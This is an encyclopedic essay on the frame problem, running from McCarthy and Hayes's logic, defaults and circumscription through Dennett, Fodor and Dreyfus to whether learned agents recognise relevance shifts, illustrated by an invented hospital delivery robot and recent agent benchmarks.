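# The frame problem and whether learned agents recognise situations outside their competence

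## Learned agents, competence and changed conditions

The frame problem is a puzzle about how a machine can act on what matters in a situation without first considering everything that doesn't. It arose in early artificial intelligence (AI), when programmers gave machines written facts to reason from. Engineers instead trained most of the agents that now steer cars, handle objects or carry out tasks on a computer, using examples or trial and error. Such an agent can be very good at its work and still keep behaving the same way when something new starts to matter. Researchers disagree about whether this is a form of the frame problem, and most of the terms for discussing it come from machine learning.

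### Written rules and learned policies

Symbolic, or classical, AI systems store knowledge as sentence-like expressions and infer from them what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a robot that has to take a tea-cup from a cupboard. Its database contains sentences about the cup's location, the room's temperature, the date, the colour of the tea-pot and the position of the robot's arms. After lifting the cup, the robot has to revise the sentence about the cup's location and can leave the one about the temperature unchanged. But if a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and the robot needs a rule to infer this.

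A learned agent acts according to a policy instead of such a rulebook. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, written $\pi(u \mid x)$, the probability of taking action $u$ in state $x$. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, in effect a very large formula containing numbers that training adjusts.

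Training adjusts the network to lower a loss or raise a reward. A loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from a target, such as the movement a human demonstrator made. A reward is a number the agent receives at each step as a sign of how well it is doing. Training on reward increases the expected total, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. People choose the examples and write the reward, but they do not list the features of a situation that the agent should attend to. The agent ends up using whatever features helped to lower the loss or raise the reward.

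The training distribution is the range of situations an agent trained on and how often each occurred. Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the one the agent now meets. Such shifts are common. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. They class this as a covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same.

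### Acting badly and not noticing

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety (2016)*, an early agenda for the field, says that a system should often perform well when conditions change and should recognise when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings meets neither requirement on noisy ones, because it makes many errors and is often highly confident in them. The agenda's other example is a cleaning robot moved from a factory floor to an office. It uses the harsh chemicals that worked well in the factory and, never having seen a pet, tries to wash one with soap.

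Either failure can occur without the other. Someone driving on snow for the first time may skid while knowing that they lack the skill for it. A robot may do the right thing in a strange situation by luck, without detecting that the situation is strange. The failure that matters most here is not recognising that a situation is new in a way that matters, which is slightly different from the agenda's second failure. An agent that monitors only its own results will eventually detect the change, but only after it has done some things badly.

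The evidence suggests that agents built on language models can be skilled at tasks without reliably recognising situations outside their competence. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested such agents on completing tasks and on holding back when they should not act, and their average accuracy was 21 percentage points higher on completing tasks. Gemini 3 Flash acted correctly in 91.7% of the cases that called for action but held back in only 43.6% of the cases that called for restraint. Opus 4.7 was the one exception, scoring slightly higher on holding back (79.0%) than on acting (76.5%).

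### Competence and skill

From here on, an agent's competence means the set of situations in which it does what its designers intended. This definition is narrower than those in everyday usage and some of the technical literature. For example, the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) contrasts systems that pursue harmful goals with systems that are incompetent at pursuing their goals, so a system that pursued the wrong goal with perfect skill would count as competent. Under the definition used here, that system would be outside its competence despite its skill.

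In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent in a simple video game to reach a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and ran on to the right-hand wall. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but does not pursue the intended goal.

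Competence also differs from two boundaries that engineers often draw: the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions for which the designers undertake to show that a system is safe, and the training distribution. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign detector built for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside its design domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may appear in too few training images for the detector to learn it. The detector can also miss a sign that the data covered adequately, because of how engineers set up the training. So an agent may lack competence even within these boundaries. It may also be competent beyond its training data, because networks often handle inputs they have never encountered. Showing that a situation is new therefore does not show that the agent will fail in it.

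One obvious objection to defining an agent's competence by its designers' intentions is that designers have no intentions about situations they never thought of. This is partly right, but a workable test is to ask what they would want if someone described the situation to them. In many cases the answer is clear. Where it is not, the boundary of the agent's competence is vague, and measuring the agent will not make it more precise.

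### Register, weigh, respond

To recognise a limit of its competence, an agent must register a change in conditions, weigh it and respond to it. It registers the change if the change alters its internal state. It weighs the change if some process in the system treats that alteration as relevant to the task. It responds if this leads it to stop, ask or adapt.

A system has to do these jobs, but it need not have a separate part for each. Gammelli and colleagues describe robots in terms of a similar cycle of seeing, thinking and acting, and note that the stages are less distinct in newer designs, where one network goes straight from camera image to movement. Such a system still has to do the same jobs, but it is harder to find out which one it failed to do.

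In an invented example, a hospital robot carries linen and medicines between wards. It trained on several months of ordinary days, with a reward for each delivery, a small penalty for each minute and a large penalty for touching anyone. On those days, staff closed a door when they did not want the robot inside and otherwise left it open. The robot learned to enter any open door because doing so increased its reward, although nobody had written that rule.

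Then the hospital holds a fire drill. Staff wedge open the doors along the escape route so that they can wheel beds through, and a beacon flashes above each door. The robot, which has a delivery to make on the far side, rolls through the first doorway, steers between the beds without touching anybody, and holds up the evacuation. It still steers as well as before, but the hospital wanted deliveries that keep out of the way of patients and staff, and by that standard the robot is now outside its competence.

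The robot may not have registered the drill. In that case, the beacon's light reaches the camera, but the network has learned to discard it because no reward in training depended on a flashing light. The network's internal activity is then the same as on any morning with open doors, so later stages have no information about the beacon to use. Trinh and colleagues suspect something similar in their game agent, whose internal state does not seem to represent the coin at all.

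Alternatively, the robot may detect the drill but not use that information when making deliveries. An engineer who recorded the network's activity could tell whether the beacon was flashing, but that part of the activity has no more effect on where the robot goes than the colour of a passing trolley.

The last possibility is that the robot weighs the drill correctly but fails to respond. Suppose it has a second output that estimates how likely it is that a delivery is appropriate, and that this estimate drops from 0.98 to 0.05 during the drill. If nobody connected the estimate to the motors, the robot continues its delivery. The robot could also respond badly, for example by making an emergency stop in the doorway, which would obstruct the beds more than carrying on would.

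A nurse in the corridor who sees a robot roll on cannot tell which step failed, but each failure needs a different repair: a network that keeps the information, training in which alarms affect the reward, or a connection from the estimate to the brakes. Real tests have the same ambiguity. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed the scene while simulated robots were in the middle of a task, and they point out that success or failure does not show whether a robot's policy detected the change.

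Some recent tests of language-model agents try to separate detecting a change from responding to it. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), an agent manages the restocking of an inventory for 26 simulated weeks. It cannot directly observe changes such as a shift in demand or a failing supplier, and has to infer them from noisy weekly symptoms. The test uses the agent's stated reasons to measure how late it detects a hidden change and, separately, how often it acts on what it has correctly concluded. Stated reasons are an imperfect guide to a network's internal processing, but the second measure isolates something close to a failure to respond. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents that identify an obstacle to their task, such as a missing prerequisite, but continue anyway.

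### When different things start to matter

The fire drill is a relevance shift, a distribution shift that changes which features of a situation matter for doing the task as intended. On ordinary days, the robot only needed to know the state of the door to decide whether to go in. During the drill, the beacon and the reason the door is open also matter.

Suppose the hospital paints its white corridors green over a weekend. On Monday, every image from the robot's camera is different, but the right action at each door is the same as it was on Friday. Although only the corridors' appearance has changed, the robot might act badly if its network had been using white walls to find the edges of doorways.

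The usual statistical labels do not separate the drill from the painting. Let $d = 1$ when a door is open and $a = 1$ when the alarm is on. In training $a$ was always 0. The correct rule, "enter if $d = 1$ and $a = 0$", held before the drill and holds during it; only the combination $d = 1, a = 1$ is new. Both changes are therefore covariate shifts by Hodge and colleagues' definition. They differ when we consider only $d$, the feature the robot actually uses. When $d = 1$, the correct action is still to enter after the painting, but it is to wait during the drill. A robot that used $d$ alone would have earned the same reward on every day of training as a robot that used both features.

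How different a scene looks is therefore a poor guide to whether the difference matters. Green paint on every wall alters far more of the image than one small beacon does. A robot that stopped at anything unfamiliar would stop unnecessarily for the paint. *Agentic Self-Awareness* similarly argues that an evaluation that rewards only abstention encourages agents to refuse work they could have done.

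Which features are relevant also depends on what the user wants. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical household robot that has seen ceramic and metal mugs at the factory and now has to fetch its owner's glass one. The material is irrelevant if the owner considers it a mug like any other, and the robot should handle it as before, but if the owner regards anything made of glass as a cup, the material determines whether this is the right object. The camera image is the same in both cases. Peng and colleagues conclude that designers cannot know in advance which changes will be relevant, and their method is to ask the user.

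Researchers can at least measure how much harm different changes do. Zhang and colleagues tested fourteen robot policies in 8,000 pairs of simulated trials. The trials in each pair were identical until the robot's hand came near a particular object, and then a single thing changed in one of them.

| Change during the task | Effect on success rate, in percentage points, across the fourteen policies |
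|---|---|
| Lighting | from a gain of 0.7 to a loss of 7.6 |
| Colour theme of the scene | from no loss to a loss of 5.5 for thirteen policies; a loss of 24.4 for one |
| Obstacle placed in the approach area | losses of 1.8 to 8.3 |
| Target object moved | losses of 23.9 to 52.5 |

Most of these policies still perform well after changes that are irrelevant to the task, but there are exceptions. Noise in the camera image reduced one policy's success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%, though the task had not changed. Moving the target caused large losses, but it changed the value of a feature that was already relevant and left the set of relevant features the same. Adding an obstacle comes closer to a relevance shift, because a patch of table that previously made no difference now does. The obstacle reduced success only slightly, but a policy could succeed either by steering round it or by following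 a path that happened to miss it.

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) presents a detector that ignores changes that don't affect performance. It checks whether a robot's results in a new environment fall below the level guaranteed in training, and it needs only a handful of trials. But each trial is an attempt at the task, which in the hospital would mean a trip during the evacuation.

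Learning may have removed the old difficulty about relevance, or it may have moved the difficulty to the moments when relevance changes. On an ordinary day the delivery robot does not seem to face the tea-cup robot's difficulty, since it goes through the door without searching a database to find out whether the date or the colour of a tea-pot bears on its next move. This suggests that learning has solved the problem, but the fire drill gives reason for doubt, because the robot learned to disregard irrelevant details in training where the alarm was also irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think the problem arises for neural networks too.

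## The frame problem, from logic to relevance

AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. They wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, from written facts, that a plan would work. In one test case, a person looks up a telephone number in a directory, dials it and starts a conversation. They couldn't complete the proof because their formulas didn't guarantee that the caller would still have a telephone after opening the directory. They added a formula to guarantee it, but realised that a longer plan would need many more. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), McCarthy defined the problem as how to avoid having to state everything an action doesn't change when giving rules for its effects.

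### Frame axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a smaller case. A program has two formulas, one for the effect of painting something and one for the effect of moving it:

- After Paint(x, c), the colour of x is c.
- After Move(x, p), the position of x is p.

Object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden, so it should now be blue and in the garden. The program can prove that A is in the garden, but not that it is blue. It can prove that A was blue just after the painting, but the move creates a new situation, and no formula connects A's colour in the new situation to its colour in the old one. The program therefore cannot rule out that the move changed A's colour.

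The missing formulas are frame axioms:

- After Move(x, p), the colour of x is c if it was c before.
- After Paint(x, c), the position of x is p if it was p before.

With these frame axioms the proof works, but the method doesn't scale. Each pairing of an action with a property needs a formula stating whether the action changes the property. M actions and N properties make MN pairings, and most actions leave most properties unchanged, so the number of frame axioms is almost MN. The example has only four pairings, two of which need frame axioms. A robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, where each action changes five properties, would need 500 formulas for the effects and 99,500 frame axioms.

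Frame axioms can also be false. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) gives an example from a world of toy blocks, where one axiom might be that taking block B off block A leaves the top of block C clear. If removing B puts block D on top of C, the axiom is wrong. So the programmer has to write thousands of dull formulas and know when each one holds.

### Defaults

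Programmers would prefer to write a single rule saying that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. The "unless" is difficult to express in classical logic, which is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Formally, if $p$ follows from a set of premises $S$, written $S \vdash p$, then $S \cup \{r\} \vdash p$ for any further premise $r$. Suppose a programmer writes, as a plain fact, that moving an object never changes its colour, and later remembers that someone might move an object into a pot of paint. Adding the exception leaves the old conclusion in place, so the program can now prove both that the object kept its colour and that it didn't.

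Non-monotonic logics allow a new premise to withdraw a conclusion. Gryz explains one of them, Raymond Reiter's default logic, in which a single rule does the work of all the frame axioms:

$$\frac{Holds(f, s) \;:\; Holds(f, Result(a, s))}{Holds(f, Result(a, s))}$$

If fact $f$ holds in situation $s$, the rule lets us conclude that $f$ still holds after action $a$, provided that this is consistent with everything else. When the object goes into the paint, we can no longer consistently suppose that it keeps its colour, so the rule doesn't apply to its colour, though it still applies to its weight.

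Defaults can conflict, as Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1987 with the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits a while and fires it at Fred. By default a loaded gun stays loaded and a living person stays alive, but here they can't both hold. Either the gun stayed loaded and Fred is dead, or the gun unloaded itself during the wait and Fred is alive. Each story breaks one default, and the logic gives no reason to prefer the sensible story, in which Fred dies.

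Researchers have since found several repairs. One, also due to Reiter, replaces defaults with a single formula for each property, listing everything that can change it. The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it, or it was loaded before and the action was neither unloading nor firing it. Waiting is not on the list, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills Fred. N properties need only N such formulas, and classical logic is enough to reason with them.

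Because of work like this, the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the logical problem "more-or-less solved". Gryz is less satisfied, and quotes Leora Morgenstern's 1996 verdict that every solution had failed in at least one respect. Solutions long had trouble with simultaneous actions and indirect effects, for example. The encyclopedia's judgement seems right for a designer who knows every way a property can change, since that designer can now write them down compactly. But a designer may miss some. For example, a formula that allows only painting to change an object's colour is false if the object can also fade in the sun.

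### The qualification problem

A matching difficulty, the qualification problem, is that no one can list every condition that must hold for an action to work. Dialling a person's number puts the caller in conversation with them, unless the page is missing from the directory, the telephone company printed the wrong number, the system is out of order or the other person has suddenly fallen ill. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven such exceptions and remarked that anyone could think of more. McCarthy's *Circumscription* begins with this problem.

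McCarthy also gave a comic version, which the philosopher Dennett quotes at length in *Cognitive Wheels*. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowing boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat may have a leak or no oars. The puzzle's wording rules out none of this, but people who take the puzzle as intended assume that there is no bridge and that the boat works.

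Circumscription is McCarthy's formal version of that assumption. The program jumps to the conclusion that the only objects with a certain property are those it can show to have it. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, mostly applies this to abnormality. The programmer writes rules with an escape clause, and the program assumes that as few things are abnormal as the facts allow. A rule for the hospital delivery robot might be

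$$Open(d) \wedge \neg Ab(d) \rightarrow MayEnter(d),$$

so that the robot may enter any door that is open and not abnormal. On an ordinary morning, no fact implies that the door is abnormal, so the program concludes that it is normal and the robot goes in. Suppose the programmer has also written that an alarm makes every door on the escape route abnormal. During the fire drill the program can no longer prove that the robot may enter, and the robot waits. Nobody had to edit the original rule.

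McCarthy (2001) applied the method to a journey from Glasgow to Moscow. The program first concludes that the traveller's plan will get him there. McCarthy then adds that the traveller loses his ticket, without changing the earlier facts, and the conclusion no longer follows. The program can conclude that a new plan, which includes buying a replacement ticket, will get him to Moscow.

This is the closest precursor to a learned agent that treats its situation as normal. In McCarthy's version the assumption is explicit, so an engineer can find $Ab$ in the program and look up what would overturn the assumption. But a fact can overturn it only if somebody has written a rule connecting that fact with abnormality. Without a rule about alarms, the robot will conclude that the door is normal even if its database contains a true sentence about the flashing beacon. The method helps because the robot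 can act before programmers have listed every exception, but they still have to think of each one.

The AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank built similar assumptions into whole scenarios. For example, a program's stored script for a restaurant visit would include a menu and a bill by default. Dennett judges that such programs do well while the world fits their stereotypes, or variations that the designers anticipated, but cannot recover gracefully when it doesn't. The designer can add a provision for each failure, but the program itself learns nothing from it. Dennett compares the programs' behaviour to that of insects that keep repeating a routine after it has stopped making sense.

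### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett introduces the frame problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 knows this but has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb out too.

Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before performing it. The bomb explodes when R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls and has started on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The last robot, R2D1, has a method for tagging implications as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

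R1 resembles early planning programs, which assumed that nothing changes except what the definition of an action mentions. McDermott called this policy letting sleeping dogs lie, and most symbolic programs use some version of it. It is fast, but it fails whenever the definition leaves out a side effect that matters. R2D1 makes no mistakes about relevance, but it fails because it has to consider each irrelevant item in order to put it on its list. Dennett concludes that a robot must be a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", without first examining what it will ignore.

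McCarthy and Hayes used "frame problem" for a narrow problem about representation, and Dennett admitted that he was stretching the term to cover what Hayes called "the whole pudding". Not everyone accepted the wider use. Zenon Pylyshyn, who edited two collections on the subject, noted in *The frame problem blues. Once more, with feeling* (1994) that some authors clarified the problem by declaring that its hard parts were not the real frame problem. There are two separate questions here. One is how to write down what an action leaves unchanged, and answering it would not have saved R2D1. The other, the relevance problem, is how to find what matters now among everything that might.

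Dennett also suggested a modest test, that a robot that makes midnight snacks should be "surprised" if the mayonnaise has set like concrete or someone has glued the beer glass to the shelf. The robot can only be surprised if it expected something else, and to expect the right thing it must already have used a good deal of information about mayonnaise and glasses.

### Anything may bear on anything

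Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, used the term even more loosely than Dennett. Hayes replied that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas" (quoted in Sperber and Wilson, *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, 1996). But Fodor gave the most influential argument that judging relevance is hard for any computer.

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, concludes that the visual system is encapsulated, meaning that much of what a person knows is unavailable to it. An encapsulated process hardly has a relevance problem, because it can only draw on its own small store of information. Thinking, according to Fodor, has no such limits. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, gives an example in which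 the result of tonight's football match is relevant to a seemingly unrelated question, whether there is beer in a friend's fridge, because the friend supports the winning team and drinks too much whenever they win.

The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether one fact bears on another depends on what else is true.
2. So nobody can mark out in advance a limited set of facts that is sure to contain everything relevant.
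3. A system that knows as much as a person does cannot check everything it knows before each action.
4. So it has to stop somewhere, and it needs some basis for stopping there.

Fodor called this last difficulty "Hamlet's problem", the problem of when to stop thinking.

One reply is that computers are very good at searching large stores of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a web search for "banana" and "mandolin", which finds every page containing both words, out of billions, in a fraction of a second. This answers the worry that a large memory must be slow to search, but a person chose the two words. The relevance problem is how a system could work out for itself to look up bananas and mandolins. Chow draws the same distinction, between keeping a search short enough to finish and making sure it covers the right things.

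Sperber and Wilson, who study how people understand one another, think Fodor was wrong to ask how people manage to use all the relevant evidence, because nobody ever does. Someone cooking for Granny, for example, might remember that she likes Italian food and decide on osso bucco, which is made from veal, without recalling her complaint that good veal is impossible to find. Sperber and Wilson propose that information is more relevant the more it changes what a person believes and the less effort it takes to process. People start with whatever is easiest to notice or remember, continue while it is producing results, and drop it when another line of thought promises more. Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking would have no general answer for someone with only one open-ended question in mind, but most people have several.

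This is a good answer to the question of when to stop. But Sperber and Wilson acknowledge that the strategy would have almost no chance of finding the right things if the things that are easiest to notice and remember were a random selection. They think evolution and learning have prevented this, which is why people attend to sudden noises, looming objects and faces. A creature's habits of attention are therefore only as good as the match between the conditions that formed them and the conditions it is in. So their account explains ordinary success better than success after a relevance shift, when the easiest thing to notice may no longer be what matters.

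### Rules about relevance

A programmer might try to solve the problem by writing rules about what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia's robot, which takes a tea-cup from a cupboard, shows why this is harder than it sounds. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the tea-pot. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now bare. The rules therefore have to mention the context, and a regress begins:

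1. To pick out the relevant facts, the system needs a rule that suits its context.
2. To apply the right rule, it has to recognise which context it is in.
3. It can only recognise the context from certain features of the situation, and has to treat those features as the relevant ones.
4. Which features are relevant for this purpose depends on a wider context, so it needs another rule.

Hubert Dreyfus made a version of this regress central to his critique of AI. Contexts can also change without notice. Ransom, in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, describes a woman at the supermarket who has no milk in her fridge, a fact that matters to her shopping until there is an earthquake. Ransom also points out that even a finite regress is a problem if it takes longer than the agent has.

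Defenders of symbolic AI can reply that the regress stops at a fixed set of features that the system always checks. This works in chess because the designer knows in advance everything that could bear on a move. But in a hospital corridor, the features chosen for ordinary days may not include the one that matters in an evacuation.

The argument shows that a system cannot choose every feature it attends to by applying a further rule, and must at some point simply react. Many machines do this. A smoke detector reacts to smoke without first inferring that smoke is relevant, because its designer has already decided that it is. If the designer was wrong, the detector has no way to detect the mistake. The regress is therefore a serious objection to making all judgements of relevance by inference from written rules, but it does not show that no machine could respond to the right things.

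Others have proposed heuristics, rules of thumb that cut a search short. Fodor objects that a heuristic limits which facts are considered without explaining why the limit belongs there, which was the original question. Chow agrees that heuristics can make the search manageable, but a small set of facts may still be the wrong set. R1, for example, behaved as though it followed the rule "consider only the things your plan is about", which took almost no time to apply but left out the bomb.

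Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality has a similar gap. A reasoner with limited time should stop when further thought is probably not worth the time and effort. This is sound advice, but to follow it the reasoner must estimate how useful a fact will be before considering it, and that estimate is already a judgement of relevance.

McDermott replies that people make mistakes too. A chess novice overlooks consequences of the position on the board. If a machine must never miss anything relevant to count as intelligent, people aren't intelligent either. In *So How Does the Mind Work*, Steven Pinker similarly argues that Fodor measures ordinary thinking against what the whole scientific community has achieved over millennia. Both replies are convincing against Fodor's more pessimistic conclusion that no computational account of thinking can succeed.

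They do not explain why people are right as often as they are, and Chow states the problem as one of reasonable success, not perfection. Dennett suggests that people plan rather badly and make up for it by remembering other people's blunders and checking their progress often. He adds that they still have to recall the right memory at the right time. The comparison with human error also leaves out when the errors happen. Two agents could make equally many mistakes, one at random and the other almost only when conditions have changed, and by McDermott's reasoning, both would be excusable.

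### Fridgeons, grue and induction

The default assumption that things stay as they are seems to rest on the observation that most things don't change when somebody acts. Fodor objected that this depends on what counts as a thing's properties. He defined a fridgeon as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. When he switches the fridge on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, and when he switches it off, they all stop being fridgeons. If properties like this count, it is no longer clear that most actions leave most things unchanged.

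A programmer can easily represent the effect on fridgeons, since one short formula covers every particle. Fodor asked what justifies leaving such properties out. The law of inertia is reasonable only given a suitable vocabulary, which the law itself does not include.

Nelson Goodman had raised the same difficulty about learning from experience. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before some future time $t$ and is green, or is not examined before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who expects all emeralds to be green will predict that an emerald first examined after $t$ is green, while someone who expects them all to be grue will predict that it is blue. Both have the same evidence, so a preference for "green" has to come from something other than the evidence.

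Sperber and Wilson respond to the fridgeon example by arguing that nothing further follows from something being a fridgeon. Knowing that food is refrigerated, by contrast, is useful because refrigerated food keeps longer and tastes different. This is a good reason to ignore fridgeons, but it works less well for grue, since a person who believed that emeralds were grue would draw definite and wrong conclusions about the next emerald. Sperber and Wilson accept that some odd concepts, such as astrological ones, support plenty of inferences. In the end they rely on evolution having favoured theories that are roughly true.

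The hospital robot is in a similar position to the person with the emeralds, since its training fitted "enter open doors" and "enter open doors unless there is an alarm" equally well. A preference for simplicity seems to help in Goodman's example, where the odd, complicated description is the wrong one, but it would favour the wrong rule in the hospital, because the staff want the robot to follow the longer one.

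Harnad (1993), in *Problems, Problems*, sees something like this in how people interpret machines. A program seems to know a lot about a room, then behaves as if everything in it ceases to exist when somebody leaves. Harnad argues that its designers had credited it with human knowledge based on a few tests, when many other interpretations fitted its behaviour equally well. In his view, the frame problem shows up whenever a new case exposes this mistake.

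James Fetzer argued in 1991 that the frame problem is a case of the problem of induction. He wrote that both are about what justifies some inferences about the future over others. Hayes rejected this, and Harnad reports that Hayes and his colleague Kenneth Ford regard many of the problems in this area as distinct. Ransom also considers the reduction misguided.

Dennett had already argued strongly for distinguishing the two. Suppose R1D1 has solved every problem of induction and assigns the right probability to each possible effect of its actions. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wagon's wheels will make a noise, with probability 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. It still has to find the belief about the bomb among all the others before the bomb goes off.

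This seems to refute Fetzer's claim if it is meant to cover the whole relevance problem. It also applies to the original problem in logic, since a programmer who knew every law of nature would still need a compact way to write down what each action leaves unchanged. But Fetzer was right about the part that fridgeons illustrate, which is how to decide which regularities to rely on. The delivery robot may never have learned that an alarm changes what an open door means, or it may have learned this but fail to use it at the doorway.

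## The phenomenological critique of symbolic AI

Phenomenology is a branch of philosophy that describes experience as people live it, without theorising about its causes. Two of its main figures, Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, held that people mostly deal with the world by doing things in it, and that detached thinking develops from the familiarity they gain this way.

Hubert Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, describes how he came to use phenomenology against symbolic AI. When he taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, students from its AI laboratory told him that philosophers had failed to understand intelligence in over 2,000 years and that the laboratory was succeeding. In 1963 he evaluated the work of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon and found it full of old philosophical ideas, such as Hobbes's claim that reasoning is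 calculation and Kant's claim that concepts are rules. He suspected that Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty had already shown why these ideas would fail. Minsky, who headed the laboratory, thought a few million stored facts would give a program common sense, but Dreyfus thought the hard part was knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation.

### What symbols leave out

In *Cognition in Context*, Michael Wheeler (2008) finds three claims in Dreyfus's diagnosis, about the significance of things, the nature of skill, and the rules a program needs if its symbols have no context.

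Significance is holistic, meaning that a thing matters because of its links with countless other things and purposes. Wheeler uses his office computer to write a paper, as part of being an academic. The same computer is linked to games, to negotiations with his son about how long to play them, to being a good parent, and so to football training on Saturday mornings. If a program had to store all these links before it could act, storing them would take prohibitively long, perhaps forever. Labelling each object with its function wouldn't help much. As Dreyfus points out, storing "for hammering" as one more fact about a hammer leaves out nails, building work and the skill of using a hammer. This is a strong objection to writing out these links by hand, though a system might acquire them in some other way.

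Dreyfus also holds that a skill is a readiness to deal with whatever normally turns up in a certain kind of situation. Wheeler reconstructs the argument from skill like this:

1. The representations that mainstream AI relies on are a form of knowing that something is so.
2. A skill is a form of knowing how to do something.
3. Knowing how cannot be reduced to knowing that.
4. So these representations cannot explain skill.

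Philosophers dispute the third premise, on which the argument most depends. Even if it is true, a program might match a skilled person's behaviour without having the same kind of knowledge. The argument is better as a warning to researchers who expect to produce skill by collecting facts than as a proof about what machines can do.

Wheeler thinks the most important claim is the remaining one, which explains why the regress of rules about relevance begins. Symbolic AI starts from elements that mean the same thing in every context, and the rules it adds to pick out the relevant ones are also context-free. In Dreyfus's example, a program can identify two dots in a picture as eyes only if it has already recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must separate shape and hair from shadows and highlights, which requires some reason to expect faces in the scene rather than clouds.

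Salay, in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, gives the example of a traffic light. Red means stop and green means go, but after an accident at the junction, a police officer may wave drivers through on red. A system that has assigned fixed meanings to the colours then needs a way to decide that the officer overrides them. On Heidegger's view, a driver responds to the whole scene, in which the officer already stands out, rather than assigning a meaning to each light and then reasoning about which one counts.

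Heidegger supported this view by observing that people ordinarily hear a motorcycle or a creaking wagon, and that it takes an artificial frame of mind to hear pure noise. If people perceive things as already significant, no rule has to add the significance afterwards. But this is evidence only about how hearing seems to the listener. Her ears still receive only vibrations in the air, and a good deal of processing may happen before she hears a motorcycle. Dreyfus accepts that an organism receives only physical energy, so he also needs to explain how a brain gets from that energy to something that matters.

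### Coping and breakdown

Dreyfus uses "coping" to mean skilled action that responds to a situation without deliberation. Someone hammering well pays attention to the job and hardly notices the hammer. Dreyfus describes someone leaving a room as using the door without experiencing it as a door. Heidegger called things that people encounter in this way "equipment".

Coping can break down when equipment is damaged, missing or in the way. Wheeler's example is a driver with a punctured tyre. She sees the tyre as the thing that has stopped her driving, and she starts to work out what to do about it. If she stepped back further and studied it as a scientist might, she would see a lump of rubber with a certain mass and other properties that have nothing to do with her journey.

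Phenomenologists have a simple explanation of how people notice changes, which is that a breakdown interrupts their activity. The driver doesn't have to keep checking her tyres, because a puncture interrupts her driving. But this explanation covers only changes that interrupt. In the hospital delivery robot example, the fire drill doesn't interrupt anything the robot does. The breakdown happens in the work of the staff, who cannot get the beds through.

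Merleau-Ponty described a subtler signal, the tension people feel while working on something when their grip on the situation is poorer than it could be. They move to relieve it, without needing to know in advance what the best grip would be. Dreyfus considers the objection that people usually feel no such tension. He answers with the example of a radio beacon that warns a pilot only when the plane strays off course, and more strongly the further it strays. The beacon is still guiding the plane when the pilot hears nothing.

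The reply is good, but the example also shows a weakness. A pilot who keeps exactly on course for an airport that closed an hour ago will hear nothing either, because the beacon measures departures from a course that somebody chose before the airport closed. A person can learn from tension that she is doing something badly by her usual standard, but it is less clear how she could learn from it that the standard no longer fits.

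### From the classroom to the racetrack

In his 2007 review of an earlier book by Wheeler, Dreyfus asks what a machine on Heidegger's lines would have to do. He thought existing attempts had avoided the frame problem. Rodney Brooks's insect-like robots kept consulting their sensors, so they had no internal model to go out of date. Philip Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a computer game in which the player and penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. It had a rule for each role an object could play, such as a block close to the player. But the designers of both systems had decided beforehand which features could matter, and neither system learned. Dreyfus wanted an account of how an agent copes when what is relevant changes.

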